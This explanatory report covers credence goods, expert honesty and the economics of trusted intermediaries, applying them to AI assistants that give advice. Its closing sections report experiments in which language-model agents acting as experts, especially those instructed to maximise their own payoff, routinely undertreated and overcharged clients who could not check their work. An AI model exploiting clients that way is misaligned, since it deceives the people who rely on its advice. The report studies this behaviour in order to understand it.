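# Keeping Intermediaries Trustworthy When AI Makes Most Recommendations

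## What do trusted intermediaries do, and what changes when AI gives the advice?

An intermediary is a person, organisation or system that helps someone choose among products, services or claims that others supply. Examples include a laboratory that puts its safety mark on a kettle, a restaurant review site, a family doctor and a pension adviser. People rely on intermediaries because checking for themselves would cost too much or require training they do not have. In the past few years, AI assistants have become intermediaries too. An AI assistant is a system built on a language model that answers questions and recommends options in conversation. Assistants that also act for the user, for example by comparing offers and placing the order, are called AI agents. An assistant's operator is the company that runs it and sets its instructions.

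### What a buyer can judge

How much a buyer needs an intermediary depends on what is for sale. In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods from experience goods. A buyer can judge a search good before paying, for example by trying on a shirt, but can judge an experience good, such as a restaurant meal, only by using it. Three years later Michael Darby and Edi Karni added the credence good, whose quality or necessity the buyer cannot judge even after using it. One of their examples was appendix removal. The patient feels the same afterwards whether the appendix was diseased or healthy, and so cannot tell from experience whether the operation was needed. Buyers face the same problem with car repairs, legal work, vitamin pills and much of medicine.

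Many purchases have some qualities that are easier for the buyer to judge than others. Someone buying a used car can see its colour immediately and judge its comfort after a week, but may never find out whether it spent three years as a taxi, even though the seller knows.

Buyers who cannot judge quality rely on rules of thumb, and sellers learn those rules. A diner who knows nothing about wine may avoid the cheapest bottle and order the second cheapest. A restaurateur who has noticed this can make the wine with the highest margin the second cheapest on the list, and the diner will not be able to tell even after drinking it.

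*Trust mechanisms and online platforms* (Watt and Wu, 2018) reduces the underlying problem to a game with two moves. A buyer decides whether to deal with a seller, who then decides whether to keep the bargain. If the seller keeps it, the deal creates a gain of 1, of which the buyer gets α and the seller 1 − α. But the seller can get more than 1 − α by breaking the bargain, which leaves the buyer worse off than with no deal. The buyer foresees this and stays away, so a trade that would have helped both never happens.

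An intermediary can make the trade work by making cheating unprofitable. Suppose cheating earns the seller an extra gain g, is detected with probability p, and costs the seller L in lost business or penalties if detected. For a seller who cares only about money, honesty is more profitable when p × L is larger than g. With an experience good, p is fairly high because the customer notices the cheating and can tell others. With a credence good, the customer doesn't notice, so p is near zero and even a heavy penalty deters little unless someone else checks. The same condition applies to the intermediary, which can also cheat.

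### Four kinds of intermediary

| Intermediary | What it observes | Who usually pays | What it loses if caught misleading people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certifier, which examines a product, firm or professional and publishes a pass, grade or seal | The thing itself, on the day of the test or through a sample | Often the firm under examination | The value of its seal, and any accreditation |
| Review platform, which collects and publishes customers' ratings | What customers noticed and chose to report | Sellers, through advertising or commission | Readers, and then the sellers who want to reach them |
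| Licensed adviser, such as a doctor, lawyer or financial adviser | The client's own case | The client, an insurer, or a product's maker through commission | The licence, and damages in court |
| AI assistant | What the user types or uploads, plus text from its training and from the web | Subscribers and advertisers | Users and reputation; it has no professional licence to lose |

Certifiers examine products most closely. To test a kettle, for example, they open it and run current through it. Their weakness is that manufacturers pay them, so a laboratory that fails too many kettles may lose business to a more lenient one.

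Reviews on a platform are limited by what customers can see. A patient can truthfully report that the dentist was gentle and punctual without knowing whether the filling was necessary. This limits how far ratings can replace older safeguards. Watt and Wu estimated that ratings and similar tools could cut the burden of occupational licensing by more than $790 million, and they wanted regulators to point out licensing laws that state and local authorities could weaken. Their case is good for drivers and holiday lets, where customers notice poor service, but much weaker for dentists.

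A licensed adviser examines the client as well as the product. A competent financial planner, for example, asks about debts and children before naming a fund. Many such advisers are also fiduciaries, which means they have a legal duty of loyalty to act in the client's interest and to avoid or manage conflicts of interest. "There's no AI that is a fiduciary," the planner Bobbi Rebell told Morga (2026), in *20% of Americans are already using AI for financial advice*. Rebell also complained that AI does not ask the client all the questions. The lack of a duty is the much more serious objection, because an operator can build an assistant that asks more questions, but only a legislature, a court or a binding contract can create a legal duty to the client.

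An assistant works mostly from other people's text, including the seals, reviews and professional advice of other intermediaries, so it can inherit their faults. Part of its revenue comes from advertisers. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) announced ads in 31 European countries for users of the Free and Go plans, and OpenAI's *Expanding access to AI with ChatGPT Ads* states that advertising does not influence the answers.

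### Error, capture and manipulation

An AI assistant could recommend a poor water filter because of honest error, capture or manipulation, and the user would see the same recommendation in each case. In honest error, the assistant relies on an outdated test or misreads a good one. In capture, an intermediary serves those it should judge, or its own revenue, instead of its users. For example, the assistant might favour the filter because the maker pays the operator a commission. In manipulation, an outsider misleads the assistant without the operator's consent, as when the maker fills the web with misleading pages that the assistant treats as evidence.

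These problems need different remedies, though. Fresher data and better training reduce honest error, but they do not remove the influence of a commission, and a more capable assistant paid by a filter maker may sell more filters. Removing the commission does not stop a stranger from planting false pages. The direction of the mistakes can help identify the cause, since bought advice favours whoever paid for it, while accidental mistakes tend to scatter. This clue is imperfect because an assistant might favour famous brands only because people have written more about them.

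One kind of failure can also lead to another as advice passes from one intermediary to the next. Watt and Wu describe a 2017 case in which the US Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, settled a complaint with two online trampoline sellers. The sellers had sent shoppers to review websites that claimed to be independent but that the sellers owned. These sites were captured, since they served the sellers from the start. If an AI assistant treated such a site's verdict as evidence today, its users would get manipulated advice even though the assistant's operator had taken no money from anyone in the trampoline trade.

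### What changes when the adviser is an AI

Someone buying a used car might once have read a magazine about the model, looked up prices on a website and paid a mechanic to inspect the engine. These sources had different owners and interests, so if one gave bad advice, another might contradict it. An AI assistant searches, compares and explains in a single conversation, and an agent may also buy the car. This saves a great deal of effort, but a single fault can affect every step with no separate source to contradict it.

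Privacy also makes bad advice harder to detect. Everyone sees the same grade from a certifier, so rivals, journalists and annoyed customers can dispute it in public. An assistant writes its answer for one person, based on that person's wording and sometimes on earlier conversations, and usually nobody else reads it. If an assistant steered anxious borrowers towards more expensive loans, no single borrower would have anything to compare the advice with.

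People may also leave the sources behind an AI answer unread. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), based on a February survey of 5,119 US adults, found that 60% read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that by December, 77% saw them at least sometimes. Neither figure measures how many people open the pages below the summary. Those who read only the summary accept the AI's choice of sources without looking at it.

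A single AI assistant can also advise far more people than a human intermediary can. In the February survey, 44% of US adults, or more than 100 million people, used ChatGPT, and 24% used Google's Gemini. A dishonest mechanic cheats the customers of one garage, whereas a flaw in a leading assistant can reach millions of users before anyone notices it. But the operator can also correct the flaw for all of them at once, which nobody can do for mechanics.

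The gains are largest for people who had no professional adviser. *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* (Kemp) reports a Gallup poll that sorted people by how well their finances supported the life they wanted. Among Americans who had sought guidance on money, 60% of the "financially fulfilled" had worked with a professional adviser, compared with 14% of the financially stressed. AI use was higher among the stressed, at 21%, than among the fulfilled, at 15%. Health care shows a similar pattern. In a survey covered by HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026), 27% of recent users said they had not wanted to pay for a doctor's visit, and 14% said they could not afford one. Healthcare Dive reports a Pew poll in which 11% of uninsured people and 7% of insured people frequently used AI for health information, a gap that persisted after Pew accounted for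 age and income.

Many of these people would otherwise have only a relative's opinion or no advice at all, so it is fairer to compare an assistant with those alternatives than with a good doctor. But they are also the least likely to have a professional who would catch a mistake. And if they use a free plan because they can't afford a paid one, advertisers help pay for their advice.

Patience is probably another advantage of AI assistants, though a smaller one. An assistant will explain a blood test as many times as a patient asks, at any hour, and can go through the terms of forty insurers, more than a tired shopper would read. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, surveyed 3,488 US adults in June and found that 22% use chatbots to learn more about a doctor's diagnosis, 20% to understand laboratory results, and 18%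 to get information on matters they are uncomfortable discussing.

It is harder to tell from surveys whether the explanations are right. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 47% of people who use chatbots for health call the information extremely or very helpful, 48% somewhat helpful, and 5% not helpful. But a diagnosis is a credence good, which means patients often can't judge its quality even after they receive it. A patient whose surgeon removed a healthy appendix may be just as satisfied as one who needed the operation.

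### How many people take advice from AI

Pew Research Center found that 49% of US adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in 2024, though the wording of the question changed in between. A quarter used them daily. Far fewer people use them for any particular important decision, and the estimates vary a good deal depending on the question.

Health is the area with the most chatbot use. In June, 34% of adults told Kikuchi and colleagues that they ever use chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes. A quarter of adults use them to work out what is causing their symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. In February, Pew asked about "medical advice" without listing purposes, and 20% reported using chatbots for it. Regular use is rarer. EMARKETER's *Consumers are skipping AI chatbots for health advice* cites an October 2025 Pew survey in which 7% used chatbots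 often or extremely often for health information, the lowest share for any of seven sources.

On money, Kemp's 18% is a share of those who sought guidance in the past year. Three-quarters of Americans did, so about 13 or 14% of all adults consulted AI. Verasight's *Three-quarters of Americans haven't used AI to manage money or investments* (2026), which surveyed 1,000 adults in March, found that 14% had researched financial topics with AI, 9% had made a decision about saving, budgeting or spending based on it, and 4% had chosen a financial company or provider. American Banker's *More Americans asking AI for financial advice* reports a much higher figure, 55%, from TD Bank's own survey. Gallup's partner, Edward Jones, also has an interest because it sells human financial advice, but Gallup drew its sample from a panel designed to represent the whole population, and its result is close to Verasight's.

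Voters have been more reluctant. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a research centre of the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. Before the November midterm elections, 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or a ballot issue, 12% to find out how to vote, and 10% to decide whom to vote for. These figures include people who only planned to use AI. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports an October survey about actual use, in which 8% said they were using chatbots for this purpose.

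The data on AI use for shopping are poor. *Tech companies want AI to shop for you* (Sataua, 2026) cites a Bank of America survey in which 72% of Americans did not plan to use AI for holiday shopping. Three months earlier, *65% of Consumers Say They Will Use AI for Holiday Shopping* (O'Bannon, 2026) reported nearly the opposite in the trade press. Differences in samples and question wording must account for much of the gap, and neither figure is strong evidence.

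The figures support a trend towards AI making most recommendations, but not the claim that it already does. None of these surveys counted recommendations. Nearly all the figures count people who have ever asked AI for advice or intend to, so someone who asked once about a rash counts as much as someone who asks every day.

The statement comes closest to being true for search, where the surveys probably understate the role of AI. In the Gallup poll, 73% of guidance-seekers relied on their own internet research. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) found that 37% of adults go first to an internet search to check a piece of midterm news, and 4% to a chatbot. Many of those searches now open with an AI-written summary, and a person who reads only the summary has taken advice from AI but tells the pollster they used a search engine.

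## When does an expert have reason to be honest with a client who cannot check?

Penalties alone do little to keep the seller of a credence good honest, because clients rarely detect cheating. Another way to keep the expert honest is to shrink g, the extra gain from cheating. If the expert earns no more from lying than from telling the truth, detection matters much less. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, worked out when a market will produce prices that remove this gain, and economists have since studied the same problem with students, taxi drivers and repair shops.

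### The model

A client has a problem but doesn't know whether it is minor or major. An expert can find out, and can offer either a cheap treatment that fixes only the minor problem or an expensive one that fixes both. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's example, a car won't run because it needs either oil or a new engine. A new engine gets the car going in both cases, so an owner who only needed oil is still satisfied.

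The expert first posts a price for each treatment. The client sees the prices and decides whether to come in. The expert then examines the problem, treats it and writes the bill. In the basic version, all clients have the same chance of a major problem, the diagnosis is always right, and a client who comes in accepts whatever the expert recommends.

The expert can cheat in three ways. Undertreatment is doing too little to solve the problem, such as a mechanic topping up the oil when the engine has failed. Overtreatment is doing more than the problem needs, such as replacing a sound engine. Overcharging is billing for work that nobody did, such as charging for a new engine after only adding oil. Clients reliably notice only undertreatment, because the car still won't run.

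An expert who can bill for work without doing it has no reason to do unnecessary work, since charging for a new engine without fitting it is cheaper than fitting it. Unnecessary work therefore appears mainly where clients can see what the expert did. This means the old advice to ask a mechanic for the replaced parts only partly protects the customer. A garage that has to hand over an old part can't bill for an imaginary repair, but it can still replace a part that worked, unless the customer knows enough to tell.

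Two rules limit the cheating. Verifiability rules out overcharging because the client can see which service the expert provided, though not whether it was the right one. Liability rules out undertreatment because the expert must solve the client's problem. Dulleck and Kerschbamer's main result is that either rule is enough to get every client the right treatment, as long as experts set their own prices and clients understand them.

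### A worked example

Erlei and Meub (2026) had AI agents play this game in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*. They first work out what self-interested players should do. Four experts compete for four clients. Each client's problem is equally likely to be big or small, and solving it is worth 10 to the client. The big treatment costs the expert 6 and the small one costs 2. A client who stays out gets 1.6, and an expert without clients gets nothing. Prices are whole numbers. Honest treatment costs 4 on average, so each client treated honestly brings an average gain of 6 for the client and expert to share.

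With no rule, the expert always gives the cheap treatment and charges the higher price, and the client expects this. The treatment works half the time, so at a price of P the client can expect 5 − P. This is better than staying out at a price of 3, where the client can expect 2, but not at a price of 4, where the client can expect only 1. Competition keeps the price at 3, the lowest that leaves the expert a profit, so the client gets 2 on average and the expert gets 1. Every client with a big problem is left with it unsolved, and half of the possible gain is lost.

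With verifiability, the expert must charge for the treatment actually given, and so prefers whichever treatment has the larger profit margin. Clients can predict this from the price list. Prices of 3 and 8 give margins of 1 and 2, so everyone will get the expensive treatment, while prices of 4 and 7 give margins of 2 and 1, so everyone will get the cheap one. At 3 and 7 both margins are 1, so the expert gains nothing from giving the wrong treatment, and the model assumes that an indifferent expert gives the right one. The client then pays 5 on average and keeps 5. An expert with unequal margins can leave the client with at most 3, by always giving the expensive treatment at a price of 7. Clients therefore go to the experts with equal margins, who earn 1 per client.

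With liability, the expert must solve the problem but can charge either price. The expert picks the cheapest treatment that works and always charges the higher price. Clients know this and ignore the lower price, so the higher one becomes a flat fee. Competition brings the fee down to 5. The client gains 5, and the expert, whose costs average 4, again earns 1. Strictly speaking, the expert overcharges every client with a small problem, but those clients knew the fee before they came in.

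Under the flat fee, the expert loses 1 on each big problem and makes 3 on each small one, so clients with small problems subsidize those with big ones. If a second diagnosis were cheap, a rival could undercut the flat fee by offering only the small treatment, leaving other experts with the costly cases.

### What equal margins require

Equal margins are attractive because nobody has to detect dishonest advice. The client only needs to know the expert's prices and costs. But few car owners know what a gearbox costs a garage, and Dulleck and Kerschbamer themselves say that assuming clients know such costs is a very strong assumption.

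The same reasoning applies to an adviser who sells nothing but is paid by commission, with commissions taking the place of margins. A broker who earns the same on every policy has no financial reason to push one over another. Medical records suggest that experts do respond when margins differ. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) reviews several cases. In Japan, where doctors often sell the drugs they prescribe, they prescribed more of the drugs with higher mark-ups. In the United States, doctors outside radiology ordered many more MRI scans once they had bought a scanner and could bill for the scans themselves.

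Dulleck and Kerschbamer suggest that garages already come close to equal margins when they charge one hourly rate for all work. This is only half convincing, because an hourly rate gives the same profit per hour but a longer job still brings in more money unless other customers are waiting. Their discussion of taxis makes the same point, since a detour costs the driver a good deal in lost fares at rush hour and almost nothing on a quiet afternoon. By this logic, a customer is safer with a busy mechanic, who has less to gain from prolonging a job than an idle one does.

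Equal margins also don't make an expert cheap. A single expert with no competitors could post prices of 6 and 10 in the example, earn 4 on either treatment and have no reason to lie. The client would pay 8 on average and keep 2, the same amount clients keep when competing experts cheat and there is no rule.

### The laboratory test

In *The Economics of Credence Goods*, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) had 936 students play the game with the same values and costs as in the example. The students played in groups of four sellers and four buyers for 16 rounds and earned about 14 euros each. The game had sixteen versions, one for each combination of four features that could be present or absent: liability, verifiability, competition between sellers, and buyers' ability to recognise sellers from earlier rounds. Unlike in the example, sellers without a buyer also received 1.6, but this hardly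 changes the predictions when sellers compete.

The table shows the versions in which sellers competed and buyers could not recognise them. The first row comes from the worked example and the others from the laboratory.

| | No rule | Verifiability | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted payoff for the client | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Actual average payoff for the client | 1.21 | 2.18 | 4.56 |
| How often clients bought | 73% | 88% | 99% |
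| Undertreatment of clients with a big problem | 73% | 53% | Impossible |
| Share of the possible gain achieved | 13% | 34% | 92% |

Liability worked almost as well in the experiment as in theory, but verifiability worked much less well. When each buyer was matched with one seller, without competition, verifiability did not help. Players achieved 16% of the possible gain with verifiability alone, 18% with neither, and 84% with liability alone. Without liability, buyers earned about 1 point per round, less than the 1.6 they would have collected by staying out.

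The immediate reason is that sellers hardly ever set equal margins. In the one-to-one games with verifiability, only about 4% of price lists had them, and about 95% had a larger margin on the cheap treatment. The most common prices were 6 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one. They look fair because an honest seller and the buyer would each earn 4 on a small problem and 2 on a big one. But a seller at those prices can earn 4 every time by always giving the cheap treatment, and so has a reason to give it even when the problem is big.

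Sellers who had set equal margins still gave the expensive treatment to 40% of the buyers who needed the cheap one, although the model predicts that such sellers will be honest. These price lists were so rare that the figure rests on few cases. Dulleck and colleagues think that the sellers' feelings about fairness explain the result. At prices of 4 and 8, a seller earns 2 from either treatment, while a buyer with a small problem keeps 6 after the cheap treatment and 2 after the expensive one. A seller who dislikes earning less than the buyer can therefore make their earnings equal by giving the expensive treatment, without losing any money. When g is zero, the expert neither gains nor loses money by cheating, so even a weak motive can determine which treatment the expert chooses.

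Liability doesn't have this problem, because a seller who can charge the higher price anyway would lose 4 points by giving an unnecessary expensive treatment, while the buyer's payoff would stay the same. Neither a greedy seller nor an envious one would therefore have reason to give the unnecessary treatment.

Buyers paid for the protection, with the average price in the one-to-one games rising from 7.08 with no rule to 7.77 with liability. The bigger reservation is that the laboratory's liability was perfect. The computer removed the option to undertreat, so no buyer had to complain, prove anything or wait for a court. The 92% in the table reflects a guarantee that never fails, which few clients outside a laboratory have.

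### Drivers, dentists and repairers

Researchers measure cheating in real markets by sending out undercover clients whose needs they already know. *Don't get taken for a ride* (Balafoutas, 2013) describes an experiment in which five people took 348 taxi rides on 16 routes in Athens. They played three roles: a local who just named the destination, a Greek who said he didn't know the city, and a passenger who said the same in English.

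A taxi ride gives the passenger some of both protections, since the meter records the distance and the passenger pays on arrival. Drivers can still overtreat by taking a detour, but they hardly ever did this to locals. They took strangers to the city, both Greek and foreign, on detours that were about twice as long on average. Greek passengers presumably knew how fares work, but foreigners did not and so could not check the bill. Drivers overcharged about 20% of foreigners, compared with about 5% of other passengers. *What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (2013) estimates that not knowing the tariff raised the rate of overcharging by about 15 percentage points, and finds no effect of the passenger's apparent income. Much as the model predicts, drivers took longer detours with passengers who did not know the city and more often overcharged those who did not know the tariff.

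Balafoutas adds that most drivers were honest, but that depends on how strictly one defines honesty. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report that 45% took at least a short detour.

The same review covers a Swiss experiment in which a patient who needed no dental treatment visited 180 dentists. Fifty of them (28%) recommended treatment. A few may have made honest mistakes, but dentists recommended unnecessary treatment more often when the patient seemed to be of low social status, which misread X-rays would not explain. The economist Henry Schneider found that more than half of the repairs car mechanics made during his undercover visits were unnecessary.

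An expert also has less reason to be honest when an insurer is paying. In an experiment in Austria, undercover customers told some computer repair shops that insurance would cover the repair. Shops cheated these customers more, mostly by charging for hours nobody had worked and sometimes by replacing parts that were fine. Shops know that a customer with insurance has little reason to question the bill.

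### When clients try to inform themselves

If ignorance invites fraud, clients might protect themselves by learning something before they consult an expert. In 2013, Balafoutas suggested memorising a few technical terms before going to the garage, or mentioning a fictitious doctor in the family.

Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2023), in *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices*, tested something close to this advice and found that it worked badly. They loosened the memory modules in twelve identical laptops, so that the machines only beeped and showed a black screen. A shop needs no parts for this repair and can see the fault as soon as it opens the case. A website that interprets the beeps lists the memory as the most likely cause and the main board as the second most likely. The researchers emailed German repair shops, either with or without a guess from the website,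 and undercover customers then dropped off the laptops.

Shops charged 38 euros on average when the customer offered no guess and 45 when the customer correctly suspected the memory, a difference that could be due to chance. When the customer wrongly suspected the main board, the average was 85 euros, or 67 excluding one bill of 450. Naming a price limit didn't help either. With a limit of 50 euros, the average was 47, and about a third of shops went over the limit. With a limit of 200 euros, the average was 87.

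Harder work doesn't explain the higher bills. In a later survey of 30 shops, 26 said that a wrong guess would not, or probably would not, add to the repair time. Shops added unneeded extras in 10 of 46 repairs after a wrong guess or a high limit, and in 5 of 71 otherwise. A customer who has read one web page can't tell a right guess from a wrong one, so saying nothing is cheaper on average. The experiment did not test customers with a precise and correct diagnosis, so the result may not apply to them.

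Online ratings were more useful. Kerschbamer and colleagues took the same faulty laptops to 58 shops in Berlin, and all of them fixed the problem. Shops with ratings above the median charged 43 euros on average, while the others charged 60. The difference is barely statistically significant, and it is a correlation, since nobody can assign ratings to shops at random. But the researchers had predicted it after seeing the same pattern in their earlier data. The result is also surprising because customers can't tell whether a bill is padded. Two assistants coded the reviews and found that the stars depended mostly on whether the staff were friendly and whether the computer worked afterwards. Apparently the shops that did better on the things customers could judge also padded their bills less.

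Theory also suggests that making checking cheaper can leave clients worse off. Kim (2025), in *Trust, but Verify*, models a client who can pay to check the expert's recommendation, for instance with an AI diagnostic tool. If checking costs too much, the client never does it and gains nothing. If it costs a moderate amount, the expert has to lower the price of the expensive treatment to make checking worthwhile, and the client keeps the difference. If checking is free, the client always checks, so the expert can drop the discount and charge the full value of the treatment. At the moderate cost, the expert still cheats sometimes, because no client would pay to check an expert who never lied.

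*Credibility in Credence Goods Markets* (Hu and Lei, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion about supervision. In its model, a third party sometimes forces the expert to report the diagnosis truthfully. Doing this more often generally doesn't benefit the client, because the expert raises prices to match. Both models assume a single expert who sets the prices. When experts compete, as in the worked example, clients should get much more of the gain from honesty.

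### Where the rules run out

Laboratory experiments strongly support liability, but it works only when the client can prove a failure. A bad repair may hold for months, and by then the car may have broken down for another reason, such as the owner's neglect. Dulleck and Kerschbamer think failure is even harder to prove in medicine. Many illnesses have no treatment that is sure to work, so a patient's continued illness is weak evidence against the doctor. Courts also can't measure pain, so a patient can exaggerate it and a doctor can deny it.

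They also describe what can happen when liability weakens but the flat fee stays. American health maintenance organisations provide care to their members for a fixed payment. In the model, this arrangement keeps the organisation honest as long as it must cure the patient. Without that obligation, the cheapest treatment is always the most profitable. Members complained that these organisations gave them cheap treatments when they needed expensive ones, and some of the organisations had sought relief from liability and sometimes got it.

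Strict liability can also lead experts to overtreat. If patients can sue for too little treatment, a doctor who isn't sure of the diagnosis has a reason to do too much. Dulleck and colleagues give this as one reason why overtreatment seems to be the main problem in medicine when it was rare in their experiment. Another is that insurers pay most of the bills.

Reputation is the usual substitute when the law can't help, but it depends on clients noticing how an expert treated them. A seller who always gives the cheap treatment still satisfies everyone with a small problem, who made up half of the buyers in the laboratory. When buyers could recognise sellers from earlier rounds, and no other rule or competition applied, they bought in 63% of rounds instead of 45%. Overcharging fell from 88% to 62%, but undertreatment stayed about the same, at 56% compared with 53%, so the buyers had become more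 trusting without much reason. Reputation had worked much better in earlier experiments with experience goods, where buyers always found out if a seller had cheated them. But when Schneider visited garages, he found hardly any sign that concern for reputation changed what mechanics did or charged.

Still, many experts are honest even when they could earn more by cheating. With no rule, no competition and no reputation to protect, 27% of the sellers in the laboratory gave the right treatment in all 16 rounds. In the Swiss experiment, 130 of the 180 dentists recommended nothing. *Individual Heterogeneity and Cultural Attitudes in Credence Goods Provision* (Tang, 2020) found that each New York taxi driver took detours either almost always or almost never.

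If honesty is this stable, finding an honest expert may help a client as much as any rule about prices. Stable honesty might also explain the ratings in Berlin, if people who pad bills also tend to be careless or rude with customers. This is a guess, and the link between ratings and honesty would no longer hold if dishonest shops learned that friendliness earns higher ratings.

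## Do AI advisers stay honest under the same rules?

Markets without effective rules depend on experts who stay honest even when they could earn more by cheating. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) tests whether AI experts do so by running the credence-goods game with people, with AI agents, and with both in the same market. It uses the same values and costs as the worked example. The AI agents all used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. Each market lasted one round, so no expert had a reputation to protect.

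### People and AI agents in the same game

A single line in the AI experts' instructions set their objective. Depending on the market, it was to maximise their own payoff, to maximise the combined payoff of expert and client, or to care only about fairness between the two. In a fourth group of markets, the instructions included no objective. When the clients were people, the AI experts were always instructed to maximise their own payoff.

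The table shows each market's income as a share of the most it could have earned. Even a market that every client avoids scores 27%, because clients who stay out still get 1.6 each. This makes the figures look higher than those from the student experiment, which are shares of the possible gain.

| Who played | No rule | Verifiability | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 61% | 65% | 84% |
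| AI experts, human clients | 37–38% | 39–43% | 83–84% |
| AI agents only | 27% | 27% | 100% |

Without liability, the all-human market did best. About two-thirds of its clients went to an expert, and roughly 30% of its experts planned to cheat at least one of their four potential clients. AI experts instructed to be selfish cheated whenever the rules allowed it, and those given no objective did so much of the time. The AI clients predicted this and, because they could not see the experts' instructions, avoided every expert, including those with kinder instructions. With liability, all the AI clients went to an expert, and their market earned the maximum. The all-human market earned less because about a fifth of its clients still stayed out.

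With no rule, human clients were also less likely to approach an AI expert (44 to 50%) than a human expert (66%). Under liability, the difference disappeared.

Experts gained from using AI, mostly at their clients' expense. Clients kept 66 to 73% of total income in the all-human markets, depending on the rule, but only 38 to 56% when they faced AI experts with no data from earlier markets. (Shares are a safer comparison than amounts because the totals Erlei reports for the two kinds of market imply different maximum incomes.) The exception was AI experts that were given records of AI-only markets. They charged 6 under liability instead of 8, and their clients kept 69%.

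Other AI experts saw 300 records of human clients choosing between price lists. Under verifiability, these experts charged 4 and 8, which gives equal margins, and 67% of clients came, about as many as went to human experts. The AI experts then gave all of them the cheap treatment, although they earned nothing extra by doing so and the model assumes that indifferent experts treat clients honestly. They had learned the prices that honest people set, and clients who relied on those prices did worse than if they had stayed out.

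### Showing clients the objective

Erlei then let about 300 human experts hand their pricing and treatment decisions to the AI. A large majority did so under every rule, and the share rose by 6 to 9 percentage points when the experts could choose the AI's objective. The most popular choices were the expert's own payoff and the combined payoff, while about 20% chose fairness. A small majority therefore picked an objective that gave some weight to the client. The experts did not know that clients might see their choice, so they had no commercial reason to look kind.

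Clients saw each expert's prices and whether the expert had delegated, and some also saw the AI's objective. When there was no rule and experts could choose the objective, showing it to clients raised the market's income from 52% of the maximum to 74%, more than people achieved without AI. Under verifiability, income rose from 52% to 72%. Under liability, the difference was not statistically significant, since clients were already protected against the worst outcome.

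The prices explain most of this. With no rule, the selfish AI charged 3 for the cheap treatment and 5 for the expensive one, while the AI that maximised the combined payoff charged 4 and 8. The selfish AI looked cheaper to a client who saw only prices, but it always gave the cheap treatment and charged 5, so its clients could expect to gain nothing. The combined-payoff AI has a reason to solve every problem, because treating a big problem properly creates 10 − 6 = 4, whereas giving it the cheap treatment wastes 2. Its clients can expect to gain 4 if it bills honestly, and still 2 if it always charges the higher price.

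So the better offer looked worse. When the objectives were hidden, 53% of clients chose a selfish AI and 20% chose one that maximised the combined payoff. When clients could see the objectives, 11% chose the selfish AI and 58% chose the one that maximised the combined payoff. Hiding the objective removed the gain because clients had to go back to comparing prices, and an expert who picked a kinder objective got no extra business for it.

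When every AI was selfish, disclosure lowered participation instead of raising it. With no rule, the share of clients who approached any expert fell from 70% to 56%, and many clients switched to experts who made their own decisions. That may be good for clients, but it gives experts a reason not to disclose their AIs' objectives. With no rule, experts earned the most, 1.9 each, when their AIs were selfish and clients did not know it. They earned 1.5 when they could choose the objective and clients could see it. Under verifiability, experts instead earned the most when they chose the objective and clients could see it.

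### Sixteen rounds with GPT-5.1

Erlei and Meub repeated the AI-only game with GPT-5.1, a later OpenAI model. They began with 600 one-round markets, 50 for each combination of rule and objective. Under liability, every client again went to an expert, whatever the experts' objective. With no rule, clients went only to the experts that maximised the combined payoff. Those experts charged 2 and 6, which just covered their costs.

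Under verifiability, all the AI clients went to experts with no objective, which charged 4 and 7. As in the worked example, those prices make the cheap treatment more profitable for the expert, so a client should expect to gain only 1, less than from staying out. None went to the selfish experts, which charged 5 and 9, although those prices give equal margins and a client could expect to gain 3 from an honest expert charging them. The clients were right to avoid the selfish experts, which planned to cheat, but they seem to have been reacting to the high price. Experts that maximised the combined payoff attracted every client by charging 2 and 3, but they lost 3 on each big problem they treated honestly, which no real firm could sustain.

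In the longer version, the same agents met for 16 rounds, in 15 markets per condition. Erlei and Meub left out liability because it had already worked. In the conditions with reputation, clients could recognise experts from their own earlier visits. Prices fell over the first few rounds and most clients started buying. The table gives average market income per round. The maximum is 24 on average, and a market that everyone avoids earns 6.4.

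| Experts' objective | Undertreatment of big problems | No rule | No rule, with reputation | Verifiability | Verifiability, with reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87–100% | 14.6 | 20.2 | 8.0 | 15.2 |
| Own payoff | 97–100% | 15.2 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 12.6 |
| Fairness | 0–5% | 22.2 | 21.4 | 19.6 | 21.0 |
| Combined payoff | 3–13% | 21.7 | 21.4 | 23.5 | 21.2 |

In the student experiment, undertreatment ranged from 36 to 73% across the same four settings. The AI experts' rates were close to one extreme or the other, and the line stating their objective affected them far more than the rules did.

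The AI clients did little to discipline dishonest experts, even though each had a record of its own past choices and payoffs. When experts were selfish and reputation was the only rule, the average price was 4.1. Since those experts always gave the cheap treatment, a client could expect to gain 0.9 from a visit, but clients still bought 78% of the time. They also tended to choose the same low-priced experts. An expert with any clients typically had about three of the four, compared with one or two among the students, so a single dishonest expert could treat most of the market.

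Adding reputation with no other rule lowered market income for selfish experts, from 15.2 to 9.8, but raised it for experts with no objective, from 14.6 to 20.2. Erlei and Meub conclude that reputation has ambiguous effects on AI agents, but their own averages suggest that the drop for selfish experts came from a chance difference in the mix of clients. The selfish experts undertreated every big problem whether or not clients could recognise the experts, so only clients with small problems got a solution. Based on prices and payoffs, about 69% of the clients who bought had a small problem in the markets without reputation, compared with about 48% in the markets with it. The game is supposed to split big and small problems evenly, and clients don't know which kind they have.

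If the problems had been evenly split, markets with selfish experts would have earned about 10 per round without reputation and 11 with it. Markets whose experts had no objective would have earned about 11 and 13. Reputation then helps slightly in both cases, and most of the reversal comes from the chance mix of problems. That mix also explains the apparent damage from verifiability in the first row. The gap between kind and selfish objectives remains after the correction.

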